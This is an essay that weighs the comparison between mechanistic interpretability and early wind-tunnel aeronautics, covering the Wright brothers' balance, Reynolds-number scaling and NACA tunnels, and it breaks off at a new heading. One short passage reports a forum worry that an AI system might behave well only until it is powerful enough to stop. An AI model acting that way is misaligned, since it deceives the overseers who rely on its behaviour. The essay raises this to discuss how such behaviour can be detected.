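# Mechanistic interpretability as a scientific method: the wind-tunnel analogy, its precedents and its limits

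## The argument: studying trained networks as early engineers studied wings

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple calculations, and a language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers record the activity of a network's parts, remove parts or add activity, and hope to learn from the results how the network works. One defence of the practice compares it with early aeronautics, when engineers measured wings in wind tunnels while the theory of flight was incomplete.

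Programmers write each line of an ordinary computer program and presumably know what it is for, but nobody writes the method by which a language model finishes a sentence, so researchers have to study the trained network to find it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares them to gardeners, who can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how the plant works. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), Surya Ganguli says of AI in general that "we hardly understand how it works".

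Guessing a network's method from its behaviour is risky. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. They also describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, it used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

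### One sentence through a language model

After the words "The Wright brothers first flew at Kitty", a good language model gives a high probability to "Hawk". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes these words roughly as follows.

The model splits the text into pieces, here about one per word, and looks up a list of numbers for each piece. The lists then pass through a series of layers, or stages of calculation. At each position in the text, every layer uses the current list and updates it by adding to its numbers. This running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "Kitty" into a probability for every piece of text in its vocabulary.

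Each layer contains components, which are internal parts that a researcher can study separately. Attention heads are components that move information between positions. For example, one head might carry information from "Wright" and "flew" to the position of "Kitty", where the model makes its prediction. Each neuron works on one position at a time and computes a single number from the list of numbers there.

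A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, so they change when the sentence changes. Its weights are the settings that determine how it calculates those numbers, and they stay the same from one sentence to the next. Training sets the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the actual next word in some stretch of text slightly more probable.

Weights and activations don't come with labels, so researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. If x is the residual stream at "Kitty" and v, a list of the same length, is the direction for "this text is about early aviation", then v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … measures how strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out one task. In this invented example,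 the circuit might consist of the head that brings the aviation feature to "Kitty" and the neurons that raise the probability of "Hawk" when the feature and the word occur together.

Researchers record activity by saving a network's activations while it processes an input. They remove activity, which is called ablation, by replacing a component's contribution with zero or another uninformative value to see how the output changes. They add activity, which is called steering, by adding a chosen direction v to the activations, so that x becomes x + αv for some strength α, to see how the behaviour changes.

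### The premises

The comparison with aeronautics amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technology can work before anyone has a theory of it.
2. While the theory is missing, controlled measurements of parts can reveal regularities that guide design.
3. Trained networks permit controlled measurements of their parts.
4. So measuring the parts of trained networks can yield an understanding of those networks, even before a general theory of them exists.

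The argument in this form has no recognised author. Its pieces turn up separately, mostly in debates about something else.

Premise 1 has the longest record. In 2017 the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi told his colleagues that their practice resembled alchemy, and called for systems built on verifiable knowledge. Facebook's Yann LeCun replied that engineering artefacts have almost always preceded the theory behind them: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun was defending the invention of new methods and "new tricks", and did not discuss looking inside trained networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophy book that quotes the exchange, notes that Rahimi's worry was not specifically about interpretability either, though the same point applies to it.

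Steam engines are at least as popular an example as aeroplanes. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) begins with Sadi Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics, lamenting that attempts to improve steam engines still went ahead "almost by chance", and describes the engine as perhaps the original black box. A column in Quanta Magazine (2021) compares AI as a whole to steam power, where the laws of thermodynamics emerged only after a long and confusing period of building engines. Both discuss general theory or AI progress, and neither argues for interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) does discuss interpretability, but there a mature theory would support the study of mechanisms, whereas in the argument above the measurements come first. Jang comes closest to that argument in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, moving from steam engines,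 vaccines and selective breeding straight to mechanistic interpretability, though her aim is to show philosophers a young science that could use their help.

One critic, Gilbert, objects in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* that engineering of this type historically relied on natural science. That seems right for aeroplanes. The Wrights had mechanics and published tables of wing data, though they came to distrust the tables and made their own measurements. Premise 1 is therefore safer in a weaker form, that the technology works before the theory is complete, which is all the argument needs. Researchers also have some secure knowledge of networks to start from, because people put the neurons in by hand, whereas the existence of molecules, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* observes, was once a controversial conjecture.

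Deep learning already has regularities of the sort that premise 2 describes. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two. The best learning rate, which is the size of the steps in training, changes predictably with the size of the model. A network's loss, its average prediction error, falls roughly as N^(−a), where N is the size of the model and a is a measured constant. Similar power laws hold for data and computing power. These laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can extrapolate to networks larger than any that exist.

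These examples support only half of the premise. Researchers obtain a scaling law by training whole networks and measuring their error, without examining individual neurons. The examples therefore show that measurement can precede theory in this field, but not that measuring a network's parts is useful. Evidence for that has to come from experiments with heads, neurons and directions.

The argument also moves from guidance in premise 2 to understanding in the conclusion. The guidance is like a table of lift measurements, which a designer can use to choose a wing without knowing why it lifts. Sharkey and colleagues narrow this gap by defining understanding of a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as better control. Understanding in this sense is close to what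 a good table provides, but it still requires knowledge of mechanisms.

### Two readings of the wind tunnel

Engineers use wind tunnels for two purposes, and the argument changes depending on which of them one has in mind.

Engineers can use a wind tunnel to measure a part under controlled conditions. They mount a wing, set the airspeed and the angle, and measure the force without interference from the weather or the pilot. The corresponding experiment uses the network the researcher wants to understand. Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head in a deployed model and the probability of "Hawk" drops from 0.9 to 0.3. This result is about that head in that model, so the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about other networks, but still has to show that the head matters in the same way for other sentences.

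A tunnel can also hold a small stand-in for a full-size machine. Engineers test a scale model and infer the forces on the real aircraft. The corresponding experiment trains a small network, studies it thoroughly, and carries the findings over to a large one. On this reading the argument needs a further premise:

5. The small network and the full-size system match in the respects on which the result depends.

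This is the similarity condition. Aeronautics has precise versions of it, the best known of which requires matching a quantity called the Reynolds number. Interpretability has no agreed counterpart. *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM*, an essay on small networks, relies on the stand-in reading when it compares them to Mendel's peas and Folkman's mice. It claims only that researchers can probably understand a small network that computes Boolean formulas (combinations of true and false), and it acknowledges that this may sound modest beside the scale of present systems.

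The objection that small networks differ from large ones applies only to the stand-in reading, where it is serious, but one study can involve both readings. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, use the term "Bayesian wind tunnel" for a training task that a network cannot memorise and whose ideal probabilistic answer they can calculate exactly. The task is a measuring rig, but they also hope it will connect small, checkable networks with the reasoning of large language models, and the similarity condition matters for that purpose.

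### The Wright brothers in writing about AI

Writers on AI often mention the Wright brothers to make a point about something other than interpretability. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) used them to describe AI progress, writing that "Today's LLMs are at the Wright brothers stage" (LLMs are large language models). He meant that the flight at Kitty Hawk showed what was possible with primitive machinery, that engineers then learned from crashes how to improve flight control, and that the language models of 2022 likewise still had many improvements ahead. The remark introduces a list of additions that might make such models autonomous. Elsewhere in the paper, Sejnowski hopes that probing language models will uncover new principles of intelligence, but he compares this to seventeenth-century physics, when vague words like "force"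 and "energy" became measurable quantities.

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many people write about AI safety, came closer to the wind-tunnel analogy. The opening essay held the Wrights up as a model for developing a dangerous technology. They worked on control for years with gliders, which they sometimes flew like kites from the ground, and added a motor only once they could steer. A commenter replied that testing an aeroplane nobody could control was very dangerous, so the brothers had to get most of their information from birds, kites and separate tests of parts instead. The commenter then asked what the equivalent of a wind tunnel would be for AI control. The question was about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and interpretability is one possible answer.

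Another participant saw a large difference between the cases, because some people worry that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, and no engineer ever had to fear this of an aeroplane. Someone else thought the evidence so far counted against such adversarial assumptions. If the worry is sound, it seems to be a stronger objection to testing behaviour than to measuring internal parts, because someone who measures the parts doesn't have to take the behaviour at face value.

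A commenter on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* disputes the picture of the Wrights as people who put steering before performance. In the commenter's account, the brothers did a "glider capability grind" and collected their own data after finding that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong. The dispute matters little for premise 2, since in both accounts the brothers measured parts because the existing theory was inadequate.

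### What researchers can measure in a network

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that conventional wisdom held for decades that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. He names Chris Olah as one of the first to try to study them systematically. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) makes the most direct case for premise 3. Olah says he doesn't really know neuroscience, but he is struck by how much easier his work is than a neuroscientist's, and he lists the reasons.

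Olah can record every neuron in an artificial network while it processes millions of images, and can return to the same neurons the next day and find them unchanged, whereas a neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and stimuli. Olah can also read the strength of each connection from the network's weights. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which, but even a finished map would not give those strengths.

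Some image networks also have relatively few distinct neurons to study, because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image. Olah counts about 150 million neurons in V1, an early visual area of the human brain, and roughly 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A research group can study those 1,000 one by one.

Researchers can just as easily intervene by silencing any neuron, forcing it to a chosen value, or editing single connections. They can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly excites a given neuron. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron responds to dogs' heads and not merely to an ear or a patch of fur, although the result depends somewhat on the constraints that the researcher puts on the image. Researchers can also all work on exactly the same network, whereas two neuroscientists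 who study the same species still study different brains. Olah and his colleagues all know one particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and each can build on what the others have found.

Neuroscientists agree that artificial networks are easier to study than brains. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) judges that access to artificial networks far exceeds what experimenters can achieve even in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with one of the simplest nervous systems known. Brain researchers often attribute an awkward result to an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state, but someone who has recorded every unit of a network has no unrecorded region to appeal to. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes artificial networks as "fully observable" and "fully malleable", so it recommends them for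 checking whether neuroscience's own tools give meaningful results. Premise 3 is the best supported of the three, but only people who have the weights have this access. Outsiders can only send text to a commercial model and read the output.

### Why full access is not yet understanding

Trained networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and a person reading one per second would need about 5,500 years to get through them. Even then, the reader would not know how the model works. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a trained network to a compiled program, the machine instructions a computer produces by translating a programmer's code. Anyone with the file can inspect every byte, run the program and change it, but they still have to work out which bytes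 go together and what they are for.

Some researchers hope to read a network's weights as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains why this is difficult. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so a single neuron contributes to several features, and to different ones in different contexts. A weight between two neurons therefore has no single meaning. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads.

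The main difference between a network and a wing is that the researcher can measure anything in the network but does not know beforehand which things are parts. An engineer who puts a wing into a tunnel already knows that the wing holds the aircraft up, and that lift and drag are the quantities to measure. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work on networks into three steps: break the network into components, propose what each component does, and test the proposals. Full access to the network makes the proposals easy to test, but it helps very little in deciding how to break the network into components.

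## What wind tunnels did for aeronautics, and where they misled

Engineers today have a good idea of how much lift a wing should produce before they test it in a wind tunnel, but Wilbur and Orville Wright's 1901 glider produced far less lift than they expected. They designed it to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot when flown as a kite in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, with the wings tilted up by 5 degrees. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself in such a wind, even at a much steeper angle.

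### The missing lift

The brothers had calculated the lift from the usual equation of the time:

L = k × V² × A × c

V is the speed of the air, A is the area of the wing, and c is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and tilt. The Wrights took c from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. The number k is Smeaton's coefficient, which gives the pressure of moving air on a flat plate and is named after John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century English engineer who studied windmill sails. Lilienthal and the Wrights both used 0.005 for k, with forces in pounds, areas in square feet and speeds in miles per hour.

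After two seasons of flying, the brothers decided that 0.0033 fitted their measurements better. The correction lowers the predicted lift by about a third. But NASA reports that the 1901 glider had produced only a third of the lift originally predicted, so even the corrected equation predicted about twice the actual lift.

More flying would not easily have shown what else was wrong, because a glider's lift depends on k multiplied by c, and an error in one looks just like an error in the other. Glides also gave few usable measurements. Wilbur told Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers, that only one glide that August was of much value for calculation, because it was the only one in which the speed stayed nearly uniform from start to landing. His letters appear in *Building a Research Establishment*, a chapter of *The Wind and Beyond* (2003), by Hansen, Taylor and colleagues.

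The brothers then mounted a freely turning wheel on the front of a bicycle, with a model wing on one side and a comparison shape on the other, and pedalled to make a wind. The wheel confirmed their suspicion that the table was wrong, but it was too imprecise for them to make a new one. So they built a wooden trough six feet long and sixteen inches square, with a fan that blew air through it at about 27 miles per hour.

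### How the balance worked

The trough mattered less than the balance the brothers put inside it. An upper beam held a small steel model of a wing, and a lower beam held flat plates. The wind pushed the plates downstream while the model's lift pulled to one side, and the two forces turned the same axle in opposite directions. A pointer showed the angle at which the forces balanced. The brothers also had to shift the upper beam, usually several times, until the model's drag no longer turned the axle.

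NASA gives the calculation. If d is the length of the balance's arms, the model's lift L turns the axle with a torque of L × d, and the plates' drag D opposes it with a torque of D × d × sin a. At balance these are equal, so sin a = L/D. The lift is k × V² × (area of model) × c, and the drag is k × V² × (area of plates), because a flat plate has a coefficient of 1 in this system. Dividing one by the other leaves:

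c = sin a × (area of plates) / (area of model)

With plates of 8 square inches and a model of 6, a reading of 30 degrees gives c = 0.5 × 8/6, or about 0.67. This calculation uses neither the wind speed nor Smeaton's coefficient, k, so the brothers could measure c first and then use their flights to find k.

Historians give different counts of the shapes the Wright brothers tested. Hansen and colleagues count more than 150 in two weeks from about 22 November 1901, while the National Park Service counts more than 200 over about two months. NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models* explains part of the difference: the brothers made between 100 and 200 models for quick trials, then chose about 30 for detailed tests. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts the formal tests at 38 models. Wilbur wrote in a letter of 15 December that he and Orville had measured about 30 surfaces at fourteen angles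 from 0 to 45 degrees.

The Wright brothers usually changed one thing at a time. Models 7, 8 and 9 had the same area and outline, six times as long as they were wide, and differed only in how deeply they curved. This helped the brothers tell a property of a wing from a fault in the balance. The lift curve of model 7 dipped at 10 degrees and bulged at 12½, and they remained uneasy about it even after repeating the readings. Then models 8 and 9 showed corresponding dips and bulges, with model 9's bulge exactly where model 7 had dipped. A balance that read wrongly at 10 degrees would presumably have erred in the same direction for both models 7 and 9.

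Accounts also differ on how wrong Lilienthal had been. Hansen and colleagues call the accepted coefficients grossly in error, while the Centennial of Flight Commission says the brothers were surprised to find his tables largely correct. NASA's explanation is consistent with both. When the Wrights tested a model close to Lilienthal's own wing, they found his figures accurate within the limits of his apparatus, but they had earlier applied those figures to a wing of a different shape, for which they did not hold.

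For the 1902 glider, the Wright brothers averaged the results of models 9, 12 and 35. All three were long and narrow, and models 9 and 12 had a shallow curve, one-twentieth as deep as the wing was wide. The new wings were therefore longer, narrower and flatter than those of 1901. The brothers never tested the exact shape they built, yet the glider overcame the earlier shortage of lift. This is a clear example of measurements on parts guiding a design without a theory of why the parts behave as they do.

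### The Reynolds number

The models were only a few inches long. Aerodynamicists compare a small wing with a large one by means of the Reynolds number:

Re = VL/ν

V is again the airspeed. L is now a length, commonly the wing's chord, the distance from its front edge to its back edge. ν (nu) is the kinematic viscosity, the stickiness of the air divided by its density. The larger the Reynolds number, the more the air's momentum matters relative to friction. Osborne Reynolds found in Manchester in 1883 that water in a pipe changes from smooth to turbulent flow when this number passes a critical value.

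Model 9 had an area of 6 square inches and was six times as long as it was wide, so its chord was one inch, or 0.0254 metres. The wind in the Wrights' tunnel moved at 27 miles per hour, about 12 metres per second, and the kinematic viscosity ν of ordinary air is about 0.000015 square metres per second. The model's Reynolds number was therefore 12 × 0.0254 / 0.000015, or roughly 20,000. A full-size wing with a five-foot chord in the same wind has a Reynolds number sixty times as large, about 1.2 million.

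Munk (1921), in *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel*, explained almost without mathematics why the Reynolds number matters. He compared the air around a small wing and a large wing of the same shape, using no outside units. His units for each were the size of the wing, the mass of a wing-sized cube of air, and the speed of the wind. In these units, the air's stickiness, or viscosity, depends only on the Reynolds number. If that number is the same for both wings, nothing distinguishes the two flows, so the air must move in the same pattern. Engineers call this dynamical similarity.

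If the Reynolds numbers differ, the flow pattern may differ too. In the old lift equation, c was fixed for a given shape and angle, but c also depends on the Reynolds number, which affects where the air turns turbulent and where it breaks away from the wing. A value of c that is correct at a Reynolds number of 20,000 can therefore be wrong at a million.

A faster fan would not have solved the Wrights' problem. To match the full-size wing, it would have had to blow air sixty times as fast, at about 1,600 miles per hour, which is more than twice the speed of sound. At that speed, air compresses in ways it does not around a slow glider. Engineers track this effect with another ratio, the Mach number, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound. Benson, writing for NASA, warns against applying a lift coefficient obtained at 200 miles per hour to an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound.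 Matching a model to an aircraft in one respect can spoil the match in another, so an engineer has to know which respects matter at the speeds in question.

### Why small tunnels favoured thin wings

Many early aeroplanes had very thin wings, and tests in small wind tunnels encouraged this design. According to the aviation magazine Flying, experimenters tested tiny models at low speeds without recognising how much scale mattered, and their results supported the mistaken guess that thin wings were better. By 1917 Ludwig Prandtl, who led aerodynamic research at Göttingen in Germany, had a tunnel large enough to test full-scale wing sections at realistic speeds, and he quickly found that thick sections were better.

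The early experimenters had probably measured correctly. Laitone (1997), in *Wind tunnel tests of wings at Reynolds numbers below 70 000*, compared thin plates with a thicker modern section in a low-turbulence tunnel, starting at a Reynolds number of 20,000. At every Reynolds number tested below 70,000, the best shape was a thin plate bent into a circular arc, with a curve 5% as deep as the chord. The Wrights' model 9 had almost exactly this shape, and it was an excellent wing at the Reynolds number of their wind tunnel. People went wrong by assuming that the best shape for a one-inch wing would also be best for a five-foot one.

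Laitone's results may also help to explain why the 1902 glider flew well despite the sixtyfold mismatch. His thin plates were fairly insensitive to Reynolds number, whereas the thicker section was very seriously affected below 50,000. The Wrights compared thin wings with one another and then built a thin wing, so most of what they learned still held at full scale. A tunnel like theirs would have been much less reliable for choosing between a thin wing and a thick one. Laitone's tests stopped at Reynolds numbers far below a million, though, so this can only be part of the explanation.

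A smooth correction for size would not have made the comparison valid either. Schmitz's *Aerodynamics of the Model Airplane* reports that wing sections behave very differently below a certain Reynolds number. A smooth trend on one side of such a threshold is weak evidence about the other side.

Wind tunnels were only part of the reason thin wings were in fashion. Some early pilots steered by twisting the whole wing with wires, and HistoryNet points out that a thin wing was easier to twist. Designers who already had this practical reason to prefer thin wings had less cause to question a tunnel measurement that supported their preference.

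### The dispute over the sphere

In 1912 Prandtl's group found that its figures for the drag of a sphere differed greatly from those from Gustave Eiffel's wind tunnel in Paris. Eckert (2017), in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*, reports that the group at first thought Eiffel had left out a factor of 2.

Eiffel, provoked, ran new tests and unexpectedly found that the sphere's drag coefficient dropped suddenly to a much lower value above a critical airspeed. The Göttingen tunnel had never reached that speed. Prandtl's group fitted a nozzle to speed up the air and saw the same drop, which confirmed that both laboratories had been right about the conditions they had tested.

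Prandtl already had the idea that explained it. In 1901, as a young factory engineer, he had worked on an exhaust system that lost pressure where its tubes widened, and he kept wondering why the air came away from the walls. In 1904 he proposed that friction matters mainly in a thin boundary layer, within which the air's speed falls to zero at the surface. Outside the layer, one can calculate the flow almost as if there were no friction.

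Air flowing around a sphere meets rising pressure towards the back. A smooth boundary layer soon slows down there and separates from the surface, leaving a wide wake of swirling air and causing a large drag. A turbulent boundary layer mixes with the faster air outside it, so it stays attached for longer and leaves a narrower wake. Turbulence in the layer can therefore reduce the sphere's total drag, which seemed paradoxical at the time.

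In 1914 Prandtl tested this by putting a thin wire around the sphere to make the boundary layer turbulent. The wake, made visible with smoke, shrank. This was a better test than another run at high speed because the wire made the layer turbulent at a speed where it would otherwise have stayed smooth, so higher speed could not explain the smaller wake.

The boundary layer's state depends on turbulence in the tunnel's own wind as well as on speed and size. The Dryden Wind Tunnel's *History* quotes a 1936 report by Hugh Dryden and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards, who estimated that this turbulence could change the drag of a sphere by a factor of 4, the drag of an airship model by a factor of 2, and the maximum lift of a wing by a factor of 1.3. So laboratories had disagreed for years partly because none of them was measuring turbulence. Dryden's group measured it with a heated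 wire, which cools faster in faster-moving air, and reduced it by passing the air through fine screens.

### Compressed air

By 1920 engineers knew that scale models gave misleading forces and had rules of thumb for correcting them. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US agency that later became NASA, found those rules unreliable. In its first tunnel, a model at one-twentieth scale reached at most a tenth of the full-size Reynolds number. A bigger model would have come too close to the tunnel's walls, and the tunnel lacked the power for a much faster wind.

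That left the kinematic viscosity, ν, the only other quantity in the formula. Munk, a former student of Prandtl's, considered replacing the air. Water's kinematic viscosity is only a thirteenth of air's, but water is so dense that driving it through a large tunnel would take enormous power, and the forces would break the model. Another engineer proposed carbon dioxide, but Munk thought the improvement was too small to justify the trouble of sealing it in.

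His answer was to compress ordinary air. Compression raises the density but leaves the stickiness almost unchanged, so at twenty times normal pressure ν falls to a twentieth. For a model at one-twentieth scale, the two changes cancel:

Re = V × (L/20) / (ν/20) = VL/ν

The NACA's variable-density tunnel, which began work in Virginia in 1922, was a complete wind tunnel inside an 85-ton steel tank. Its air moved at only about 51 miles per hour, but compressing it to twenty atmospheres brought small models up to the Reynolds numbers of flight. The staff first checked the tunnel on models of several aircraft, then measured the wings in common use and developed families of related shapes from them. The NACA published the results, and manufacturers used them to choose wings.

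Although the NACA had built this tunnel to remove errors of scale, it still made thick wings look worse than they were, as the earlier small tunnels had. *Correction of Profile-Drag Results from Variable-Density Tunnel* describes later tests of three symmetrical wing sections in a tunnel with less turbulent air. Drag rose less with thickness there than in the compressed-air tunnel. To investigate, engineers fixed strings to one section in both tunnels to make the boundary layer turn turbulent at a chosen point. The comparison suggested that an adjusted, or "effective", Reynolds number would roughly account for the difference.

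### Measurement beside theory

Theory and measurement overlapped throughout these years, as the dates show.

| Date | Measurement | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | Francis Wenham builds the first wind tunnel and finds more lift than Newton's theory predicts | |
| 1883–1884 | Horatio Phillips finds that curved wings lift much more than flat ones | Reynolds identifies the number that governs turbulence in pipes |
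| 1901 | The Wrights measure their model wings | |
| 1902–1906 | The Wrights glide, then fly with an engine | Kutta and Joukowski derive lift from circulation; Prandtl proposes the boundary layer |
| 1912–1914 | Eiffel and Göttingen settle the sphere dispute | Prandtl extends the boundary layer to turbulent flow |
| 1914–1919 | Göttingen tests hundreds of wing profiles | Prandtl develops and publishes his theory of wings |
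| 1922 | The variable-density tunnel opens | Munk publishes a theory of thin wings |

Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia showed that, for air without friction, the lift per unit length of a very long wing is ρVΓ. Here ρ is the density of the air, V is its speed, and Γ is the circulation, a measure of how strongly the air flows around the wing. The first part of this theory appeared before the Wrights' powered flight, but the brothers designed their aircraft from their own measurements. The theory ignored the wing's tips. Prandtl's theory for wings of finite length came later, and Eckert traces it to measurements that Prandtl's students made under wartime contracts.

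Munk doubted that theorists could find better wings by mathematics alone, so he started with a wing that had already performed well in tests and fitted a theoretical analysis to it.

This supports the premise that a technology can work before its theory is complete, and that measurement can guide design in the meantime. But theory contributed more to wind-tunnel work than the premise implies. Engineers needed the idea of a boundary layer to explain the drop in drag that Eiffel found, and they needed Reynolds's law to know which small-scale tests to trust. The law could show when two experiments were comparable, though not which wing was best, and it had been in print for nearly forty years before aircraft engineers made much practical use of it. Whether anyone has found a similar law for neural networks therefore matters to the argument.

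In one case theory predicted an effect years before wind tunnels could show it. In 1929 Walter Tollmien predicted small waves that grow in a smooth boundary layer before it becomes turbulent. For years no experimenter could detect them, and some must have wondered whether they existed. Experimenters detected them in the 1940s, in a tunnel that Dryden had helped to design, where the wind's fluctuations were as small as a ten-thousandth of its average speed. The turbulence in an ordinary tunnel would have hidden the waves.

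### Designing propellers from a table

A propeller is harder to analyse than a wing because it turns as it moves forward, so each part of the blade meets the air at a different speed. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tackled the problem by measurement. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes tests of 48 model propellers, whose shapes he spread fairly regularly across the range of possible designs. He wanted coefficients that designers could use and other laboratories could check, and he planned to compare them later with results from full-size propellers in flight.

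The model propellers were three feet across and turned in a stream of air 5½ feet wide. The experimenters kept the wind steady, mostly at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, and varied how fast the propeller turned. A weighing beam measured its thrust. To measure torque, they put a spring in the drive shaft and an electrical contact on each side of it. When both contacts closed at the same moment, the experimenter heard a click in a telephone receiver. A load on the propeller twisted the spring, which stopped the clicks. The experimenter then moved one contact around until the clicks returned, measured the angle it had moved to find the twist, and used a calibration to convert the twist to torque.

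Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, published a 1979 study of this work that is listed beside the test reports in Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*. He called the method parameter variation. Engineers repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing the features that define it or the conditions in which it runs. With enough measurements, a designer can pick a propeller for a given aircraft and engine without being able to calculate how air moves around the blades.

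Vincenti considered engineering knowledge quite different from the theoretical insight that science provides, not science with the theory left out. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* recounts that he drew this distinction when discussing what the builders of the Britannia Bridge, an earlier case, had learned. Whether such knowledge amounts to an explanation is a separate question. Vincenti also thought engineers used theory. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, a talk he gave in 2001, described research engineers using experiments to judge how well a theory would serve a designer. Durand himself used an existing method of propeller calculation to shape the fan that drove his tunnel's wind, and he ended his report with a brief discussion of the law that relates models to full-size propellers.

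The propeller tests also had a flaw that could not be found by comparing Reynolds numbers. Full-size blades bend as they turn, and the models did not bend in the same way. Hansen and colleagues consider the error large enough to invalidate model tests. A table might still have ranked two propellers correctly if both bent by similar amounts, but nobody could have known from the models alone whether they did. In 1927 the NACA opened a tunnel with an airstream twenty feet wide, driven by two submarine engines. Its staff could run a real propeller on a real fuselage there and measure optically how much the blades bent.

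### How engineers came to trust the results

In 1921 some critics still argued that tunnel tests were worthless for design, and Munk, who was trying to build a tunnel, admitted that the critics had some justification. Confidence grew as engineers found ways to detect a tunnel's errors.

The Wrights and Durand began by checking their instruments. The Wrights built one model to resemble a curved surface that Europeans had already tested, and another to resemble a wing by their American rival Samuel Langley. Published figures existed for both, so the brothers could check their technique before relying on it for new shapes. Durand calibrated his airspeed gauge against a standard instrument and measured how much energy the air lost on its way into the test chamber.

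Comparisons between laboratories were harder to arrange. In 1920 Joseph Ames of the NACA called for wind tunnels to be standardised so that researchers could relate results from one to those from another. Prandtl and many others replied, and the NACA drew up comparative tests, but the worldwide standard was never fully achieved. Munk reported that most results from Göttingen's two tunnels agreed when the Reynolds numbers matched, even though one tunnel was extremely turbulent. He also warned that some flows are so sensitive to slight changes in shape or smoothness that even a test at the same Reynolds number may not reproduce them. He suspected that in such cases two apparently identical aeroplanes might also differ.

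Agreement between wind tunnels is weaker evidence when the tunnels share a design. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the US Navy and the NACA all built tunnels to designs from Britain's National Physical Laboratory. If the original had a fault, the copies probably shared it, so their results could have agreed and still been wrong. Eiffel and Prandtl learned more from their disagreement because they had built different tunnels and run them at different speeds.

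The most demanding check on wind tunnels was to compare their results with measurements made in flight. At the suggestion of Jerome Hunsaker, a naval officer and engineer, the NACA made two models of a Curtiss Jenny, a common biplane. It used one to measure lift, drag and turning forces, and the other to measure the distribution of pressure. Pilots then flew the real aircraft while instruments took the corresponding measurements. The comparison confirmed that tunnels could predict how an aircraft would behave, but it also showed that the corrections for scale were unreliable, which led the NACA to Munk's compressed-air tunnel.

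Leigh Griffith, the engineer in charge of the NACA's laboratory, wanted to go further and fly the same machine his staff had tested. In 1931 the laboratory opened a tunnel thirty feet high and sixty feet wide. It could hold an aircraft with a wingspan of up to 45 feet, so engineers no longer had to infer the aircraft's behaviour from a small model. Ash, Britcher and colleagues later used the tunnel to measure a full-size reproduction of the Wrights' 1901 glider.

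## Recording activity: from brain recordings to probes

When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s, they did not know what its cells would respond to. They lowered a fine electrode until it picked up the electrical pulses of one cell, then projected shapes onto a screen and listened for the cell to fire. Spots of light had little effect. Then one cell fired strongly as they slid a glass slide into the projector, and they worked out that it was responding to the faint straight shadow of the slide's edge. The cell fired for a line at one angle and stopped firing as the line turned away, while other cells responded to lines at other angles.

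Researchers have since found artificial neurons that behave similarly. *Curve Detectors* examines neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network from Olah's comparison with neuroscience. It focuses on them because researchers disagreed about whether networks consist of meaningful features. If every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, researchers would have a path to reverse-engineering a whole network, but the paper acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful.

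Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how the cortex makes an edge-selective cell. In their proposal, several cells that each respond to a spot of light lie in a row, and all of them feed one further cell, which fires when light falls along the whole row. Their recordings fitted this proposal, but recording from one cell doesn't reveal which cells feed it. The recordings were therefore much better evidence that a cell fires for vertical lines than that the brain detects vertical lines in this way.

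### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

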